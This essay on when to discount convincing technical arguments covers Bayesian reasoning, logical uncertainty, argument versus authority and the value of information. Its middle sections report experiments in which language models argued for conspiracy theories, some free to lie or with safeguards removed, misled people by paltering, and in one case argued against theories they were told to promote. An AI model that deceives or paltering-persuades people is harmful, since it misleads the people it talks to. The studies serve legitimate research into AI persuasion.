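# When to Stop Updating on New Technical Arguments in Contested Fields

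## What it means to stop updating on an argument

Updating means changing how confident you are in a claim because of something you have learned. Textbooks mostly cover updating on data, such as a blood test result, but people also update on arguments. This is harder to do well in a contested field, where informed people disagree on central questions and no accepted test has settled them. Examples include nutrition science, parts of social psychology and AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Anyone who follows such a field keeps meeting technical arguments, which are chains of reasoning, proofs, models or statistical analyses that take specialist skill to check. Many of them look right to readers who can't fully check them. To stop updating on such arguments is to leave your confidence where it was even when they look right to you. This can be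 a sound response to the limits of your expertise, or an excuse for ignoring conclusions you dislike.

### Alexander and the pseudohistorians

The best-known defence of the practice is *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* (1952), which he counts among the best of the genre. The book claims that the accepted histories of ancient Egypt and Israel are five centuries out of step. Alexander found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, he couldn't believe he had been dumb enough to fall for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted, and he kept changing his mind like this for several more rounds.

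Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments because he read other cranks. (In a later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he recalls also believing Graham Hancock's modern version of the Atlantis story as a teenager.) Each crank seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the theories had to be false, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the field, so he decided to believe what professors of archaeology believe.

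Alexander uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to mean declining to change your mind in response to arguments in a field where you know that false ones convince you as easily as true ones. If someone has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked quite differently from the way historians think, he would rather not hear it. If they insist, he will agree that it makes complete sense and keep his old opinion. He calls this the correct Bayesian action.

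Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters and withdraws that trust only from "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He would have other people be much more cautious, because he thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone nearly all of the time. He thinks people should learn it last, after every skill that helps them tell which ideas are correct. His model is doctors. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and then, moments later, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If the error rate is anything like that, doctors are right to wait for repeated studies and meta-analyses. But Alexander is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments in this way. They are more likely to end up as Velikovskians or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover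 that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

The restriction to particular fields matters because a reader can be more gullible about one chapter of a book than the next. Velikovsky's more famous *Worlds in Collision* (1950) argued from the myths of many cultures that around 1500 BC Jupiter threw out a giant comet, which briefly stopped the Earth's rotation and later became the planet Venus. In the Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsy* (2022), the historian of science William Ashworth, who studied physics as an undergraduate, recalls his first reading of the book. He was awed by the comparative mythology, of which he knew nothing, but laughed at the celestial mechanics. According to Ashworth, astronomers in 1950 also had no problem with the mythology but were appalled by the physics. Specialists in the ancient world were much less impressed. When the Egyptologist David Lorton went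 through one chapter of *Ages in Chaos* in 1984, he found mistakes that a basic knowledge of the ancient languages would have prevented.

### Being convinced as a kind of test result

To see whether Alexander is right about the "correct Bayesian action", it helps to have the rule in front of us. Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. Your prior is your confidence in a claim before you meet the new evidence, and the two core norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets them out, are that your degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability and that, on learning something, you drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the rest in proportion. For comparing a claim with its negation, the handiest version is the odds form, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives as:

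posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a disease that one patient has for every four who don't, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/30, or 3, and a positive result moves the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Counting gives the same answer, since among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 positives, or about 43%, are sick.

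A reader now takes the place of the blood test. The observation is "I read the argument for this claim and it convinced me", and the prior is again 20%. The rates in this table are invented.

| Chance the argument convinces the reader if the claim is true | Chance it convinces the reader if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after being convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
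| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

Alexander puts himself in the bottom row for ancient history, and the contradictory cranks are good grounds for doing so. Suppose, for illustration, that he had read five theories that excluded one another and that all five had convinced him. At most one could be true, so at least four false theories had got past him. His rate of falling for false theories in this field was therefore close to 100%. No probability exceeds 100%, so true theories could not convince him much more often than that, and his likelihood ratio could not be much above 1. He could work this out without knowing which theory, if any, was right. (The estimate is a bit harsh, since some of his cranks were gifted writers and a duller false argument might have failed.)

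The claim about Bayes holds, given its premise, but it doesn't support Alexander's statement that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the revisionist is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves your confidence at the prior, which need not be zero. Someone who gave Velikovsky a 2% chance of being right before reading the book should still give him 2% afterward.

The rule also applies to arguments that fail to convince. If an argument would convince you equally often whether its conclusion is true or false, it would also fail to convince you equally often, so a reader in the bottom row who finds an argument feeble has learned nothing from that either. For the reader in the top row, a failure to convince has a likelihood ratio of 10/70 and should lower a probability of 20% to about 3%. A reader can't use Bayes' rule to justify both ignoring strong arguments for a claim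 and treating weak arguments for it as evidence against it.

Sticking with a prior is only as good a policy as the prior itself, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior good. Some permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Alexander sensibly gets his from the professors, but a person who grew up among Velikovskians and followed the same rule would remain a Velikovskian. Alexander partly concedes this when he notes that most people protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds "weird", and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird.

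### Arguments that contain no new data

A blood test gives a doctor new information about the patient, but many technical arguments offer only reasoning from things the reader already knew or could have worked out. Standard Bayesian theory has the awkward implication that such arguments shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The theory requires you to be certain of every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian has nothing to learn from a proof.

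Real people don't know everything their beliefs imply. In *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives examples such as not knowing the 12th digit of pi, or accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change when you have miscounted it yourself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of how to reason about agents that are part of the world they think about, calls this logical uncertainty.

It affects the best scientists too. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this makes trouble for Bayesians. If you are already certain of the evidence E, its probability is 1 whether or not you assume the theory T, and Bayes' rule gives

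P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

On this calculation, Mercury could not have raised Einstein's confidence in his theory. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replies that Einstein already knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit but learned in 1915 that his theory implied it. If he had built the theory to fit Mercury, he would have learned nothing by finding that it did. Garber finds it absurd to call ignorance of logic irrational and ignorance of facts merely unfortunate. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no worse a failing than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

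Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds this into a general theory, starting from an idea of the philosopher Ian Hacking. He considers the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out, by observation, reasoning or any other means, rather than the logically possible worlds. Suppose there are three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B" but you haven't noticed. As far as you can tell, each could be true or false, which makes eight combinations, and you are allowed to be more confident in A than in C. Once you notice what C is, you can rule out four of the eight, and you must be at least as confident in C as in A. Your old opinions may therefore become untenable without any new data. Pettigrew's other example is a first-year logic student who checks a formula with a truth table and grows more certain of it as each of the four rows comes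 out true.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) offer a partial solution to the problem of forming sensible opinions about mathematical statements before they are proved. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Their algorithm learns to assign high prices to provable statements well before anyone has proved them.

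So an argument that contains "nothing new" shouldn't be ignored for that reason. But the logic student ruled something out with each row they filled in, and a reader who finishes a forty-page proof feeling that it makes sense has ruled out far less. That reader has mostly observed their own reaction. The value of that observation depends on how often such reactions are right, which again depends on which row of the table above the reader is in.

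### Four different responses

People who say they "don't update" on some kind of argument can mean several things. Alexander shifts from one meaning to another within two sentences, when he says he doesn't want to hear about the Bronze Age and then says what he'll do if he has to.

**Not reading** is a decision about time. A correspondent quoted by Astral Codex Ten gets emails every day from people with crank theories of computer science, quantum mechanics and AI. The correspondent can't write 25,000 words refuting each one, so he or she relies on a quick impression that the sender seems like an idiot. Deciding not to read an argument doesn't commit you to a view of how good it is. You may have learned a little from its title, or from who is excited about it, but you have not weighed it. Whether you should have read it depends on the effort involved. Pettigrew holds that we can fairly blame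 people for not thinking something through when the expected benefit to their later decisions exceeds the effort.

**Reading but giving no weight**, the bottom row of the table, means studying an argument without treating your own feeling of conviction as evidence of whether it is right. You may still learn a lot, such as what the two sides disagree about or which premises somebody could test. You can also change your mind on other grounds, for instance because the specialists change theirs.

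**Giving a small weight** suits a reader who does somewhat better than chance. It is a cautious compromise for a single argument, but small weights multiply. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 20% to 23%, while five independent arguments with that ratio raise it to 38%. If one advocate wrote all five, or if they share an assumption that you can't check, most of that increase is a mistake. Giving no weight avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to round a ratio of 1.02 down to 1.

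**Giving full weight** to an argument means changing your view as much as its content warrants, as you would after checking every step. This seldom means accepting the conclusion outright. If, for example, an argument has five independent premises and you are 90% confident in each, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. Once you have confirmed that the conclusion follows from them, you should either be at least 59% confident in it or lower your confidence in a premise. Philosophers disagree about what to do when the conclusion seems absurd but you can't find a flaw in the argument.

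### Argument and authority

Alexander ends up trusting professors over arguments. Yudkowsky appears to recommend the opposite in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, in which a man called Arthur hears counterintuitive claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur assigns Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics and argue for it as well as they can. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's takes several leaps of faith, and Arthur assigns David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

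Suppose Arthur now asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, and the two cases are equally good and the references check out. He also asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which turn out to be about the same. Barry's lead over Charles mostly disappears, while David keeps his large lead over Ernie. Yudkowsky concludes that once you know the arguments fully, you have very little left to learn from authority, whereas someone who knows only the authority still wants to hear the arguments.

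He explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and when it is running the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. If all you know is that it's night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and hearing that it's also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians call this screening off: one piece of information makes another irrelevant once you have it. Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for expertise:

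truth → goodness of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of a good argument somewhere, and through that, of truth. If you can see how good the argument is, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky does not think the equation holds exactly in real life. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, even after you have heard the argument. Few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and judging the other steps may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He grants that you should believe E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on Bayesian probability, slightly more readily than Yudkowsky if both said the same thing. He adds that, because "algebra trumps authority",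 he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

Yudkowsky's most important concession, which he states twice, is that Arthur has to know enough to understand the technical arguments. Otherwise they are "just impressive noises", and how far he should believe them depends a great deal on who is making them. Alexander doesn't know enough to judge arguments about the Bronze Age, which resolves most of the conflict between the two essays. Yudkowsky's chain includes how good the argument is, but not how good it seems to the reader. That impression would be a separate branch from the argument's quality, beside expert belief. A competent reader's impression tracks the quality closely enough to stand in for it and screen off expert belief. Alexander's impression of arguments about ancient history tracks almost nothing. Since he can't observe their quality, expert belief is the best evidence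 he has left, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning he should go with the professors.

Yudkowsky also sets a second condition, which gets less attention: Ernie's argument includes everything that persuaded Ernie. Published arguments in contested fields are rarely that complete. Researchers also rely on unpublished failures and a sense of which methods tend to break, and even a capable reader won't find these in the paper. When a paper leaves out some of an expert's reasons, the expert's opinion is still evidence beyond what the paper contains.

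Most readers of technical work are somewhere between Arthur and the young Alexander, able to check some steps and not others. Ashworth, for example, could not judge the Babylonian myths, but he could see that Velikovsky had treated hydrocarbons as if they were carbohydrates, and that the orbits were impossible. The theory needed a comet to become Venus, so its faulty physics was enough to refute it, whatever Jaynes or anyone else might have thought of the book. But if Ashworth had known only mythology and found the myths in order, he would not have been justified in accepting the comet. An error that you are competent to recognise, in a step the conclusion needs, can justify rejecting an argument on your own authority, but finding no error in the parts you can't judge justifies very little.

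From the two essays, Alexander and Yudkowsky still seem to disagree about how often an ordinary reader is in Arthur's position. Alexander thinks this almost never happens, while Yudkowsky writes for people who might catch a slip in Jaynes's algebra. Their disagreement is about how well people judge arguments, which researchers can measure.

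## Estimate how well you can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

Whether you should ignore convincing arguments, as Alexander does about the Bronze Age, or follow them, as Yudkowsky's Arthur does about physics, depends on how much more often you are convinced of true conclusions than of false ones. This likelihood ratio can differ a lot from one field to the next.

Two hypothetical readers, Nina and Omar, each read arguments for the same 1,000 claims, of which only 100 are true, so each claim has a prior of 10%. Arguments for true claims convince both readers 80% of the time. Arguments for false claims convince Nina 70% of the time and Omar 10%. Nina ends up believing 80 true claims and 630 false ones, so a claim that has convinced her has an 11% chance of being true. Omar ends up believing 80 true claims and 90 false ones, so a claim that has convinced him has a 47% chance. Dividing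 the rate at which true claims convince a reader by the rate at which false ones do measures how well the reader tells them apart. This ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, for Nina and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for Omar. Even with Omar's very good ratio, he is wrong slightly more often than right when an argument convinces him of a claim this unlikely.

You can improve your ratio most by accepting fewer false claims. Omar's ratio would rise only from 8 to 10 if he learned to recognise every true claim, but it would double to 16 if he halved the rate at which he accepts false ones.

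Alexander argued that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is "no evidence either way". This holds only when the ratio is exactly 1. Nina has learned something from being convinced, though very little. The ratio can also fall below 1. Someone with a weakness for surprising theories might find 60% of true claims convincing and 80% of false ones. If they give a claim a 10% chance of being true and then find it convincing, they should lower their estimate to about 8%.

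Becoming harder to convince helps only if it cuts your acceptance of unsound arguments by a larger proportion than your acceptance of sound ones. If Nina becomes twice as strict about everything, she accepts 40% of sound arguments and 35% of unsound ones, and her ratio is still 1.14. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports an example in which a language model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, rather than a person, sorted research proposals that experts had already judged. With a standard prompt, the model accepted every sound proposal and 94.6% of the unsound ones, a ratio of about 1.06. With a harsher prompt, it accepted 74.4% of the sound proposals and 44.4% of the unsound ones, which raised the ratio to about 1.7.

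### How people respond to arguments for false claims

Experiments have tested how ordinary people respond when someone argues well for something false, though nobody can look up their own ratio. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it in text with a language model. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model that argued for one was nearly always arguing for a falsehood. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models were allowed to lie.

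| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the effects of promoting and debunking the theories were statistically indistinguishable in size. Among the newer models, Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories and Gemini at debunking them. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against a theory when told to promote it, which lowered belief by 14 points. Among the models that did as instructed, debunking was not consistently more effective than promoting.

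These are average shifts in belief, so they don't translate directly into a ratio, but one result from the first experiment comes closer. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If a shift of that size counts as being convinced, the ratio is about 2.3, which would raise a prior of 10% to about 20%. The later experiments showed the same pattern. It may only mean that people drop a suspicion more easily than they adopt one, but it is some evidence that a complete change of mind is more informative than a small shift.

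Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and about as effective as before at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all and often talked people out of it. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as before. The participants in this experiment were presumably no better at judging arguments than the others, but their conviction was a better guide to the truth because the model had fewer ways to make a false case. Your ratio therefore depends partly on who is arguing with you.

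But a reader can check every sentence of a paper, find them all correct, and still miss what is wrong with it. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of what the model said in favour of the conspiracies was true. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the third, which had the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context.

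After hearing the case for a theory, participants were told that the model had misled them, then had another conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points among those who had talked to the unguarded GPT-4o and by 15.4 among those who had talked to the standard one, leaving the groups 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. The corrections worked, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that people can weigh two cases and pick the better one, because the true case came last and came with a warning that the earlier one was misleading. The fourth experiment is more reassuring, because correcting false claims made in a debunking conversation did not undo the debunking.

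### The effect of sheer quantity

False arguments seem to do so well partly because people respond to the number of claims they hear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

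The researchers then made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners hardly noticed inaccurate claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Thirteen group averages are not much data, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little,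 a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that a given listener finds compelling, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

A capable advocate can produce 37 claims for a false conclusion too, which matters more for estimating your ratio than the exact mechanism does. If you feel convinced by the mass of considerations but haven't checked any of them, that feeling should therefore count for little. The claims needn't even be false. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds even though 95.7% of its claims passed a threshold for accuracy. People moved less when they knew that it was trying to persuade them, but if they discounted its good and bad arguments equally, they were no better at telling them apart.

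### Do these results apply to researchers?

Several writers doubt that laboratory results on AI persuasion carry over well to the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have agreed to pay attention, don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part. Linch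 (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects more than the experiments and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

The election evidence is weak, since advertisements aren't conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. But even if Tadepalli is right, a researcher reading a technical paper has also agreed to pay attention and usually assumes that the author is honest. In those respects, the researcher is more like a participant in the experiments than like a voter deleting a text message.

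In other respects the comparison is unfair to researchers. The conspiracy experiments deliberately recruited people who were undecided, and the models were usually free to invent evidence, which most researchers don't do. A paper also can't answer your objections as a chatbot can. According to Simon's summary of an experiment with more than 42,000 people, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message. Most importantly, researchers have expertise, though it's not clear how much this helps. More educated participants in the conspiracy experiments were slightly harder to persuade, but if that holds in both directions, it doesn't improve the ratio. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among people who knew less. Neither result is about specialists reading in their own field. But a nutrition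 researcher reading a proof about AI systems is a lay reader, and the experiments probably describe that situation fairly well.

Some direct evidence about specialists comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first scored the proposals alone. At that stage, when two of them compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

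We can roughly estimate the researchers' accuracy without knowing which proposals were better. Whenever two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong. They disagreed 47% of the time, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 76.5% (53% plus half of 47%), and it would be that high only if they were right every time they agreed. If they make mistakes independently, their accuracy is about 62%, or about 1.6 right judgments for every wrong one.

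This is a little harsh. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers discussing their disagreements and attributed 21% of them to different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which needn't be errors. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. After the discussions, the judgments researchers were strongly confident in matched those of colleagues from outside the conversation 68% of the time. So experts' first impressions were close to worthless in this test, but talking to a colleague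 and setting aside the judgments they weren't sure of helped a good deal.

The project's main purpose was to test AI models. From the confident judgments, the team selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these rankings 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most of the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

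The labels, however, record experts' preferences, not which research turned out well. If the whole field shares a mistake, a model that avoids it loses points. We therefore can't tell from a low score on *TASTE* whether a model has poor judgment or just different judgment. The same is true of a junior researcher whose supervisors dislike their proposals.

### Measuring your own ratio

None of these studies gives the ratio for a researcher who spends an afternoon on a technical paper. But you can roughly estimate your own, which is better than assuming you are Arthur.

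The most direct way is to record your judgments and check them later. For each argument you read, you can note its conclusion, whether it convinced you, and what would settle the matter, such as a replication, a retraction or a computer-checked proof. It's best to do this the same day, because you may not remember later how convinced you were. In the policy experiments, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The record also needs to include arguments that didn't convince you, because without them you can't calculate how often sound and unsound arguments convince you.

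Suppose that 40 of your entries eventually get settled, 15 as true and 25 as false, and that you had found 12 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones convincing. Your rates are 80% and 60%, and your ratio is 1.33. With so few cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.0, so your judgment could be anything from slightly worse than useless to moderately good. You could still be fairly sure that your ratio isn't the same as Omar's. Few questions in contested fields get settled, and those that do are probably the easier ones. To get more cases, you can judge old papers whose fate you don't know, or forecast which studies will replicate, as psychologists have done.

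If nothing in your field ever gets settled, you can test yourself on planted errors. You can ask a colleague to take twenty arguments that specialists accept and damage half of them by reversing an inequality, dropping a condition from a theorem or removing a control group. Because paltering (misleading people with true statements) works so well, your colleague should damage some by leaving out a known counterexample or a contrary study. You then read all twenty without knowing which are damaged, and count how many intact and how many damaged arguments you judge to be sound.

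This test measures how well you recognise sound arguments. Recognising true conclusions is a slightly different skill, because people often argue badly for things that are true. Suppose you pass 90% of the intact arguments and 60% of the damaged ones, a ratio of 1.5. If half of the arguments for true conclusions in your field are sound, they will convince you 75% of the time on average. Arguments for false conclusions will convince you 60% of the time, because they are all unsound (a sound argument reasons validly from true premises, so its conclusion must be true). Your ratio for telling true conclusions from false ones is therefore only 1.25. Natural errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, since the author and the referees have already missed them.

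You can also test yourself without an answer key by reading rival arguments that can't all be right, which is how Alexander discovered his gullibility about ancient history. You can pick ten questions on which one capable author defends a claim and another defends its denial, so that exactly one of each pair is correct. You then read both cases, alternating which side you read first, and note whether each convinced you before you start the other. If both sides convinced you on six of the ten questions, at least six of the ten false conclusions convinced you. Even if all ten true ones did too, your ratio was only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and an argument of this kind should not take you from 10% to more than about 16%. The test only detects credulity. A reader who finds every argument weak will never be convinced by both sides, but may still be unable to tell which is right.

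## Decide whether to read the argument at all

A reader like Nina, whom false claims convince almost as often as true ones, gains very little from reading one more argument, and she may be worse off for it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for someone who reasons correctly, relevant information never makes a decision worse on average if getting it takes no time, effort or money. The proof is sound, but few readers of technical arguments meet its conditions.

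### Why free information should help

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* explains the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow. A bet on the winner earns $1, a bet on the loser costs $2, and you can also choose not to bet. A bet now would lose 50 cents on average, so your best option is not to bet. But suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and you can hear an accurate weather forecast first. A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. Whatever the forecast, you can make a bet worth 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2, or 25 cents. Your best option without the forecast was worth nothing, so the forecast is worth 25 cents.

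Good's general inequality is

Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

Here E is something you might learn, a is an act you could choose, and EU is expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now. The left side is the expected utility of learning E first and then choosing the best act given what you learned, averaged over everything you might learn. The left side minus the right side is the value of information, the expected improvement in your decisions from learning E before you act. It is never negative, and it is zero only if one act would be best whatever you learned.

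In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by imagining a US government that wants to maximise national income. It could impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state separately. Choosing separately can't yield less, because every state earns at least as much as it would under the single regime. Likewise, learning before you act lets you choose the best act for each thing you might learn, whereas deciding now commits you to the same act in every case.

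"Free" means that getting the information takes no money or time and doesn't make you miss other opportunities. The information also has to be true, but a false tip can still give you true information. If a stranger at the track lies to you that A will win, you still learn that the stranger said so. Good also assumes that you choose the act with the highest expected utility, that looking doesn't affect the outcome of the race, and that you are certain you will update by Bayes' rule.

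### Doubts about your own updating

Neth rejects the last of these assumptions. Even someone who always updates correctly shouldn't be certain of doing so next time, since people have strokes and commit well-documented fallacies. Without that certainty, a person can be rationally required to refuse free information.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. The stakes are the same as in the horse race, so any bet loses 50 cents on average. If Ann hears how the first flip landed, she should ignore it. But she thinks there is a chance ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become confident that the coin is "due" to land the other way, and bet. Hearing the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her.

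The first flip is irrelevant in that case, so Neth gives another in which it matters. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after one head Ann should be 2/3 confident of another. She can make a modest bet on heads that wins or loses $1, or a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. She makes the modest bet, worth 33 cents on average, if she updates correctly, and the reckless one, worth −$2, if she overreacts. (Neth has her overreact to 90% confidence, but the two bets tie there, so she must be slightly more confident to prefer the reckless one.) If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than 1/7, she should refuse to look at the first flip.

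Neth proves that any doubt about your updating makes it right to refuse free information in some possible decision, provided your mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. This doesn't mean you should refuse often. For example, Ann should still look at the first flip if she thinks her chance of overreacting is 5%.

We can extend the horse race in the same way, with an invented chance q that you will back the wrong horse after hearing the weather report. That bet is worth 0.25 × $1 − 0.75 × $2, or −$1.25, so the value of listening in dollars is

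(1 − q) × 0.25 + q × (−1.25) = 0.25 − 1.5q

Backing the wrong side loses five times as much on average as backing the right side gains, so you are better off not reading the argument if q, your chance of backing the wrong side after reading it, is more than 1/6. Even a reader who picks the right side four times out of five would do better not to read it. How reliable a reader needs to be depends on what they might do after reading, so someone who might quit their job over a paper needs a lower q than someone who might add a footnote.

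### Ahmed and Salow's counterexamples

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for people who know they will update correctly. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can be in any of 60 positions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones. You can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays $1. Before looking, you should buy neither. If the hand is at 53 and you look, you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become 67% confident in "even" and buy the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so you know in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents.

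The range 52 to 54 only comes up when the hand is at 53, but Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't use this to work out the answer, because a glance doesn't tell you exactly which range it has left you with. If it did, you would know the hand's exact position, and nobody can get that from a glance. Good had assumed that an observation always tells you which one of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.

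The clock example is contrived, and the problem arises only if your confidence is spread fairly evenly over the three positions. If a glance left you 80% confident in the middle one, looking would help. But a reader who feels convinced after finishing a proof may also find it hard to say exactly what they have learned.

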